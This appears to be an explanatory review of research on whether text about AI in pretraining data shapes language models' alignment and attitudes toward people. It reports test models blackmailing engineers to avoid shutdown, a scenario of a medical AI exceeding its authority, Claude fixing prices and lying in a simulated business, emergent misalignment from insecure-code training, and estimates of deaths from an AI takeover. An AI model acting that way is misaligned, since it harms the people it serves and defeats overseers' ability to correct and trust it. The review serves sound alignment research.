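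The filtered model's results are the most relevant to ordinary web text because they reflect what people write about AI. The model had seen very little text about AI and still tended to choose the aligned action. Perhaps it relied on text about honest employees and good advice elsewhere in the corpus. If so, ordinary writing about people does more than writing about AI to make a model choose the aligned action.

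Other explanations are possible. The filter removed nearly a tenth of the corpus, including a lot of science and software, and none of the four models was trained with an equal amount of unrelated text removed for comparison. The filter also removed friendly and neutral descriptions of AI, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of hostile characters. Each version was trained only once because training took about 20,000 hours on a high-end processor, so some of the difference between models may be due to chance.

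### After post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When both were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, and the model trained on aligned examples did so on 9%.

The model trained on misaligned examples ended up better than the unfiltered one, much as a moderate amount of 4chan text led to less toxic models in Li and colleagues' experiment. But when Tice and colleagues added misaligned examples only toward the end of base training, the harmful effect lasted through post-training.

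Timing mattered for the aligned examples too. Adding 500 million tokens of them at the end of training led to a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when about ten times as much text was spread throughout training. A count of AI characters in the whole corpus would miss the effect of timing because it doesn't include when each token appears in training.

The post-training was also a weak test of whether a company could remove the remaining differences. Its safety examples dealt mostly with toxicity and dangerous requests from users, while the questions were about deception and power. GPT-5.2, a commercial model from OpenAI, chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, so better pretraining text could improve its result on this test only slightly.

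Further training could also undo the good results. Tice and colleagues trained all four models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. Each model then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model pretrained on aligned examples recommended "absolute censorship". Models given harmless further training on code and multiple-choice questions mostly kept the misalignment rates they had after post-training.

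### Misaligned choices without hostility

An AI can make a misaligned choice in these tests without any ill will toward people. In one scenario, a medical AI believes it knows a better treatment than the ones the doctors are considering, but it isn't authorized to recommend it. The misaligned action is to present the treatment as if it were within the AI's authority, on the grounds that the patient's welfare comes first. An AI could do this out of concern for the patient. The aligned action is to respect the limits on its authority and explain them.

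Many of the other scenarios test obedience and openness toward developers. An AI that lets its developers retrain it, reports its own faults and never hides its reasoning would do very well, even if it cared nothing for people. The drop from 45% to 9% therefore shows that text about AI can change whether a model chooses to deceive or disobey in a scenario. It is much weaker evidence about whether such text makes a model kind or hostile.

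### A larger model and more realistic tests

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an attempt to extend these results to a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model on 230,000 of the aligned documents from Tice and colleagues (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of misaligned documents, while a third copy received neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, but no safety training.

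On the original questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps than before, and the gaps were smaller still on the textbook questions. On seven tests of conversation, the two models trained on AI documents usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained without them. The three models' average results on tests in which they acted as agents did not differ significantly.

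One of the conversation tests comes closer to measuring an attitude toward people. It presents difficult situations in fields such as health, education and law, and scores the answers for concern about long-term outcomes, respect for people's choices and prosocial reasoning. The model trained on documents about misaligned AIs scored highest, followed by the model trained on documents about aligned AIs. Both scored substantially higher than the model trained on neither.

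OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment a more prominent subject for the model, which then learns good behaviour more easily during later training. If so, whether the text discusses how an AI should behave matters more than whether the AI in it behaves well. But the documents may have made the models better at recognising tests, which OpenAI did not control for. The 340 million tokens may also have been too few to change behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

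Text about AI can have more specific effects on large models. In a follow-up paper that co-author Young summarises, researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents that describe AIs as misaligned in a special mode, marked by a new token, and aligned otherwise. They report that the misalignment generalised selectively to that mode. A model might similarly learn from fiction that HAL 9000 kills people without generalising this to every AI.

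### Blackmail and science fiction

Anthropic has made the strongest public claim that fiction affected a commercial model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) revisits tests from 2025 in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Euronews (2026) quotes the company as believing that the behaviour originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the researchers name science fiction as the most likely source of such unsafe behaviour.

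Anthropic's evidence is mainly about what reduced blackmail in tests of Claude. *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on prompts very similar to the blackmail test reduced blackmail but did not improve performance on a separate assessment of alignment. It also reports that training on stories about AIs behaving admirably, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, improved alignment even on tests that did not resemble the training text.

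This shows that good stories can help, but not that bad stories caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause of a problem. A model could also learn blackmail from crime novels and news reports about humans, or infer that a threat would prevent the shutdown. OpenAI's results make it less likely that bad stories were the cause. On its version of the blackmail test, both models trained on AI documents behaved better than the model trained without them, even though one set of documents described misaligned AIs. However, those documents discuss the AI's reasons for its choice, which a film about a killer robot may not do.

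AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* responds to the criticism that warnings about dangerous AI, such as the group's scenario *AI 2027*, might make models trained on them dangerous. Tice and colleagues give some support to the view in its title. They found that a model trained on aligned examples did about as well whether or not they had also filtered out ordinary text about AI. Developers may therefore be able to add good examples without removing the warnings.

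## Whether prevalence tells us what attitude a model will have

To get from a count of web pages to a model's attitude toward people, someone would need an argument with five premises:

1. The measured shares of hostile and kind text reflect the attitudes that the text expresses.
2. Training makes a model reproduce those shares.
3. The disposition of the system that acts is the average of those attitudes.
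4. That disposition survives post-training.
5. It also survives as systems become more capable.

If any of these is false, a model could still turn out kind or hostile, but the count would not be a good reason to expect it.

The first premise holds only in part. The audits give a rough figure for pages that promote hatred or violence, but there is none for care or for attitudes toward humanity. Better audits could provide those figures, but even with perfect counts, the other four premises would still need support.

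### Prediction in context

Suppose that 3% of the writers in a corpus are hostile to people, the other 97% are friendly, and a model has learned the corpus perfectly. The odds that an unknown text comes from a hostile writer are 3 to 97. If hostile writers are 100 times as likely as friendly ones to use the text's opening, the odds rise to 300 to 97, or a 76% chance. If friendly writers are 100 times as likely as hostile ones to use it, the chance falls to 0.03%. The model is therefore about 2,400 times as likely to continue in a hostile writer's voice after the first opening as after the second.

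The model matches the 3% only on average over all the openings in the corpus. Suppose hostile writers use the first opening in half of their texts and friendly writers use it in 0.5% of theirs. It then begins about 2% of all texts. The model continues 76% of those as a hostile writer would, and 1.5% of the rest, for an average of 3%. Training makes a model reproduce the corpus's shares on average, as long as the openings it receives are a fair sample of the corpus.

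Nearly every conversation with an assistant starts with text that identifies the next speaker as a helpful AI assistant. Few web pages start that way, so these openings are far from a representative sample of web text.

Prevalence still has some influence, because it sets the starting odds, which the context then changes. The table compares the invented corpus with one that has a tenth as many hostile writers. The fourth column adds two more sentences, each ten times more likely to come from a hostile writer.

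| Hostile writers in the corpus | After a friendly-looking opening | After a hostile-looking opening | After two more hostile-looking sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.03% | 76% | 99.7% |
| 0.3% | 0.003% | 23% | 97% |

Having fewer hostile writers in the training text changes a model's attitude a lot after an ambiguous opening, but hardly at all once the context is clear. This fits a finding by Hu and colleagues. When they gave base models only the words "We are" or "They are", most of the models showed about as much bias as the training corpora.

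The best argument for relying on prevalence is that it acts as a starting tendency of this kind. Tice and colleagues define an *alignment prior* as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws from when it acts as a particular persona, or character. Their experiments with text about AI suggest that such a prior exists and that training text can change it. But the prior is defined for a particular persona, so the relevant measure is how often similar characters behave in aligned or misaligned ways, which could be very different from the share across the whole corpus. An auditor would have to know which characters a model treats as similar to an AI assistant, and nobody can yet determine that from a corpus.

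A friendly context doesn't guarantee a friendly continuation. A model that has learned how scams work will predict that a message beginning "Dear friend, I am worried about your savings" goes on to ask for a bank password.

### One character or an average

If three of an author's 100 characters are cruel, we can't infer from that how cruel the author is. Marks and colleagues compare a base model to an author who writes many characters, and they describe several views of what is acting when the model later works as an assistant.

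On the "operating system" view, the model only runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the Assistant, the character that post-training refines. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, the model is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. On the "router" view, which lies between these two, post-training may build a simple mechanism that switches between characters to serve an aim none of them has, such as keeping users engaged.

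Depending on which of these views is right, the system's disposition would depend on one character's traits, on goals that may resemble no writer's, or on whatever post-training rewarded. None of the views makes it an average of the corpus. Someone who thinks it is an average would have to argue that the Assistant is a blend of all the writers, weighted by how much each wrote.

Marks and colleagues cite a study of models' internal activity that counts against a blend. It found an axis corresponding to how much a character resembles an assistant. The Assistant was at one extreme, close to helpful, professional human characters, whereas an average of everyone would presumably be nearer the middle. The same axis existed in the base models, so post-training seems to have selected a region that was already there.

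Narrow training provides further evidence that a model's attitude isn't an average of the attitudes in its pretraining text. After researchers trained models to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code, the models expressed a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues attribute this to what the code implies about its author, since a programmer who secretly adds security flaws is more likely to be malicious. When the researchers changed the prompts to ask for insecure code, training on the same answers didn't have this effect. The pretraining text was the same in both cases, so the proportion of hostile text in it can't explain why only the first training made models hostile.

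Hostile text may still matter by supplying characters that later training can bring out. In GPT-4o, researchers found an internal feature that strongly controlled this kind of misalignment and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. A model may need to have been trained on text about malicious people before slight malice in later training can make it act like one. How much of this text it needs is unknown, but if a small amount is enough, the difference between 0.3% and 3% hateful pages in a corpus might not matter much.

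Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say they are unsure how complete their account is. They think models' observed behaviour so far gives little reason to prefer any one of the operating system, the router and the shoggoth over the others.

### Predicting kindness and having it

Yudkowsky and Soares reject any inference from the attitudes in the training text to the model's own attitude. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, they imagine an actress who learns to predict each individual drunk in a bar. Doing this would not make her drunk. If it did, she would think sloppily, confuse one drunk with another, and make worse predictions. Training that rewards good predictions would therefore steer her away from drunkenness.

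They consider the reply that people often predict anger by feeling a little of it themselves. They answer that this works for humans because all human brains share the same basic structure, so each of us can use our own as a template for someone else's. A language model starts out with nothing in common with the people it has to predict, so it can't use this shortcut.

On this view, even a corpus made up entirely of one attitude wouldn't tell us what attitude the model will have. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a model trained only on humanity's kind utterances. They think it might express beautiful sentiments and move them to tears, but that the sentiment still "wouldn't be real". By the same reasoning, a model trained only on hateful text would not hate anyone either.

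The argument is a good reason not to infer an inner attitude from kind words. It is weaker evidence about what training removes, because the analogy depends on a state that impairs prediction. An actress who became kinder while studying nurses would not get worse at predicting them. Training a model to predict text therefore has no obvious tendency to remove kindness, though it doesn't obviously have to produce it either.

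How much this matters to people depends on whether anything other than the character ever decides what the system does. If the actress plays a conscientious nurse in every situation, including ones she never rehearsed, her patients get good care whatever she feels. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something unfamiliar behind the character to take over eventually. Marks and colleagues think training is more likely to reuse the characters a model has already learned than to build a separate agent from nothing, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for wings and flippers. In a shorter piece on the same theory, they write that training seems to produce human-like behaviour by default, and that Anthropic wouldn't know how to avoid it.

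There is some evidence against the idea that a post-trained model contains a hidden agent with strong goals of its own. Outside the format of a conversation, post-trained models mostly continue text as a base model would. Given a request for a poem about cats without that format, Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as part of a programming file and continued the file. We might expect an agent pursuing its own goals to show them in such cases, though an agent hiding its goals would not.

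### How little kindness would be enough

Paul Christiano's case for hope requires AI systems to have only a little kindness, not to be kind on average. In his exchanges with Nate Soares, he defines kindness as the share of its resources an agent would spend on helping weaker agents get what they want. He thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources this way. Humans are the only highly intelligent species we know of, and they evolved to be kind without being designed for it, so he finds it strange to be confident that AI systems will have a million times less kindness. Human preferences also mix many separate motives, and the more motives a mind has, the more likely it is that at least one of them is kind.

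Christiano adds that developers train models to imitate people who are known to be kind, in settings where everyone expects the models to seem kind. This part of his argument does rely on the training text, but only on the text containing some kindness. A corpus that is 5% kind text would support it almost as well as one that is 50% kind text, so his argument is compatible with the view that prevalence tells us very little.

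Soares's main objection is that "caring about weaker agents' preferences" can mean many things, most of which would end badly. A system might grant people's wishes without checking whether doing so would ruin them, or turn people into beings that are easier to satisfy. Similarly, in *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier...*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human text makes concepts such as love and friendship more prominent in a model, but say this "doesn't help much", because caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target.

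Christiano replied that ordinary kindness isn't so delicate. He argued that someone who wants to help a creature and sees that it hates the help will try something else, and that they don't need a complete theory of what is good for the creature to avoid murdering it. The exchange led Soares to think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people around and alter them instead of killing them.

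People's treatment of animals is also less reassuring than the figure of a millionth suggests. They spend money on protecting animals, but far more on raising them for meat. A system with an equally mixed attitude toward humans might sincerely care about them and still do them enormous harm to get something it wanted more.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates the odds for the hopeful view. He assumes that misaligned AI systems have already seized nearly all power, and asks how many people would die. The systems might expand industry until it made the Earth uninhabitable. Keeping people alive through this would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the systems would have at least a slight motive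 to keep people alive. He gives a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, for instance because the systems were impatient or were racing one another. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70% chance that the systems would have a small motive and that it would be enough.

Much of the 85% rests on considerations other than the training text, such as the possibility that aliens or other distant parties would reward the AI for sparing people. A reader who replied to Greenblatt put the chance that training would produce a suitable preference at about 1%, and the chance of any motive to spare people at no more than 10–15%. The reader argued that if developers reliably made an AI care about people, it would probably not seize power in the first place. Both sets of estimates are personal judgments that don't draw on measurements of a corpus.

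Christiano and Greenblatt both think an AI takeover would be dangerous even if the AI were a little kind. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50% than 99%. Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill about half of all people, with a 25% chance of extinction.

### Whether kindness and malice cancel

The idea of a net attitude assumes that kindness and malice can be added up. Adding them works when both concern the same outcome. If a system values a person's survival at 3 for one reason and at −2 for another, it will act as if the value were 1.

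Hostile and prosocial attitudes usually concern different outcomes. A system could want people to stay alive and also to suffer. These motives don't cancel out, because the system can satisfy both by keeping people alive and hurting them, which might be worse for them than indifference. Similarly, a prison guard who brings one prisoner extra bread and beats another has not treated the prisoners neutrally on average.

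In a very powerful system, slight motives can matter as much as strong ones. If protecting everyone takes less than a billionth of its resources, a system that cares about people only slightly may still do it. But tormenting everyone could take just as little. If a system devoted a billionth of its resources to each, its two opposite attitudes would add up to zero, but either one could determine what happened to every person alive.

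Greenblatt thinks a system's slight care for people could save them from dying as a side effect of industry, when their deaths would gain the system almost nothing. It would probably not save them from a system that found killing useful for gaining power, or that actively wanted them dead. He considers an active wish to kill unlikely, and gives it an 8% chance of causing deaths on a large scale. Such a wish could arise, for example, because people are so prominent in the training text that a system develops strong and peculiar preferences about them. Kind and hostile text could both contribute, since both are about people.

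Averaging over situations hides a similar problem. In the invented corpus, a friendly opening had a 0.03% chance of a hostile continuation. If a system made 10,000 independent decisions with that chance of malice in each, the probability of at least one malicious decision would be about 95%. If one such decision killed a lot of people, kindness in the others would not make up for it. For a system with that much power, the worst thing it might do in a situation it is likely to meet is more informative than how often it is kind.

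### Asking models what they think of people

Researchers can also question the models directly, without studying the corpus. In *Measurement of LLM's Philosophies of Human Nature*, Ni, Wu and colleagues (2025) adapted a questionnaire that the psychologist Lawrence Wrightsman designed to measure people's beliefs about human nature. It covers six dimensions, including how trustworthy people are. The researchers report that current models show a "systemic lack of trust in humans", and that more capable models show less trust.

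Low trust is a belief about how people behave, which is different from the net attitude that the argument from prevalence tries to predict. A nurse may expect patients to lie about how much they drink and still look after them devotedly. Two systems could therefore get the same score on the questionnaire even if one wants to protect people from one another and the other despises them.

It is also unclear whose beliefs the answers express. A base model asked to fill in the questionnaire as a retired judge would answer as it predicts a judge would, and it would probably give more hopeful answers as a primary school teacher. A post-trained model normally answers as the Assistant. Its answers may reflect pessimistic news reports in the pretraining text, or post-training that taught it to be cautious about users' claims. To separate these two influences, researchers would have to give the questionnaire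 to models trained on different corpora, before and after identical post-training.

Psychologists have tested the original scale on people for decades, but that doesn't establish how a model's answers relate to its conduct. Agents like those that Wang, Gu and colleagues tested, which did not favour their own group over humans, might report very little trust in people and still treat them fairly.

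Ni and colleagues also had models work through simulated moral situations and revise their values as they went. This raised the models' measured trust in humans more than telling them to adopt a persona or follow an instruction did. Either the models' outlook changed or they learned to give more trusting answers, and only tests of behaviour in other situations could show which.

*A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) examines trust in particular people rather than people in general. Models and human participants read descriptions of people and decided how far to trust them in four scenarios. The models' decisions followed the descriptions much more rigidly than the humans' did. Models generally treated signs of benevolence as a strong reason to trust someone, whereas humans relied more on competence and integrity, and in financial matters often trusted a benevolent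 person less. A model can therefore have a low opinion of people in general and still readily trust someone described as kind. If so, its average level of trust is a poor guide to how it will treat a particular person.

### After post-training

Developers then try to change whatever tendency pretraining produces. Tice and colleagues found that the effects of their pretraining text weakened after post-training but persisted. They also cite research on "alignment elasticity", in which models resisted further training and reverted to tendencies learned in pretraining. These results are the best support for the fourth premise.

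An experiment on compassion gives a less encouraging result. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 3,000 synthetic documents. The documents linked being a helpful AI assistant with concern for animals, and described organisations that did better when they considered animal welfare. None contained instructions to care about animals. For comparison, the researchers trained the model on example conversations in which an AI answered questions about animals compassionately.

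On a 26-question test about animal welfare, the model trained on documents scored 77% and the one trained on conversations scored 40%. Training on the documents also increased compassion toward humans on a separate 15-question test, though all the training text was about animals. This suggests that a model can generalise kindness from one kind of being to another. A related worry is that it might generalise hatred from one group to everyone.

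The advantage then disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated instruction-following examples. Commercial post-training uses far more than that. Tice and colleagues also used far more, yet some of the effect of their pretraining text survived. One possible reason is that their model had trained on about 5 billion tokens about aligned AIs, while the compassion model had trained on about 5 million tokens. Tendencies learned from trillions of tokens of ordinary web text might be even harder to remove.

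The comparison between documents and conversations is also uneven, because the model trained on documents learned from about 27 times as many relevant tokens. The gap between 77% and 40% may therefore reflect the amount of data more than its format. The Gemini model that wrote the documents also graded the answers, so it may have favoured reasoning that resembled its own.

Post-training can also give a model tendencies that its base model lacked. Marks and colleagues wrote messages in which a user tosses a coin to decide between two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to choose and one that it tends to avoid. They stopped each message just before the result and had the model predict the next word. In one example, heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails"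 1% of the time. Across 50 such messages, its base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

The post-trained model showed an aversion to the harmful task even when completing the user's words, so the aversion had spread beyond the Assistant's part of the conversation. The base model was trained on the same web text but showed no such preference. For this behaviour at least, the share of kind or hostile pages in the corpus would not have predicted what the post-trained model did.

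### As systems become more capable

The last premise is the hardest to test, because it concerns systems that don't exist yet. Marks and colleagues expect that much larger amounts of post-training could produce goals that belong to no character in the pretraining text. Programs have learned to play chess and Go better than any human through reinforcement learning, without human games to imitate, so training can produce skilled pursuit of a goal without any characters to draw on. The more of a system's ability comes from such training, the less we can probably infer about its aims from its pretraining text.

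So far, they have not noticed the Assistant's character becoming a worse guide to behaviour, even though post-training grew substantially during 2025. This is an informal impression of their own company's models. It is also little evidence of kindness, since a recognisably human character can behave badly. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated business with instructions to maximise profit, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations, as some human managers do.

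Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharper break from training. They think a more advanced AI will pursue whatever goals emerge from its many internal drives, in circumstances very unlike its training, and that a drive loosely related to a human concept could by then lead it to pursue something quite different. A system able to think for a long time about its own values might also conclude that it should be kind to some better kind of mind than ours.

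Competition is a simpler way that AI systems could lose their kindness. If caring for people uses resources and several AI systems are competing, those that care less will tend to do better and to build successors like themselves. Christiano accepts a version of this argument for training, saying that a system trained long enough on tasks where kindness is a serious disadvantage would eventually lose it. He doubts that ordinary training is like that, because being kind to people usually helps a model score well.

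Ni and colleagues found less trust among more capable models in their questionnaire results, which hints that attitudes change with capability. But more capable models also tend to have had different training data and more post-training, so the correlation doesn't show that capability itself lowers trust. A better test would train models of several sizes on two corpora that differ only in how much kindness they contain, give them all the same post-training, and compare how they treat people when kindness requires giving something up. If the difference in behaviour between the two groups shrank steadily with size, prevalence would predict the behaviour of the most powerful systems poorly, even if it predicted that of small models well.
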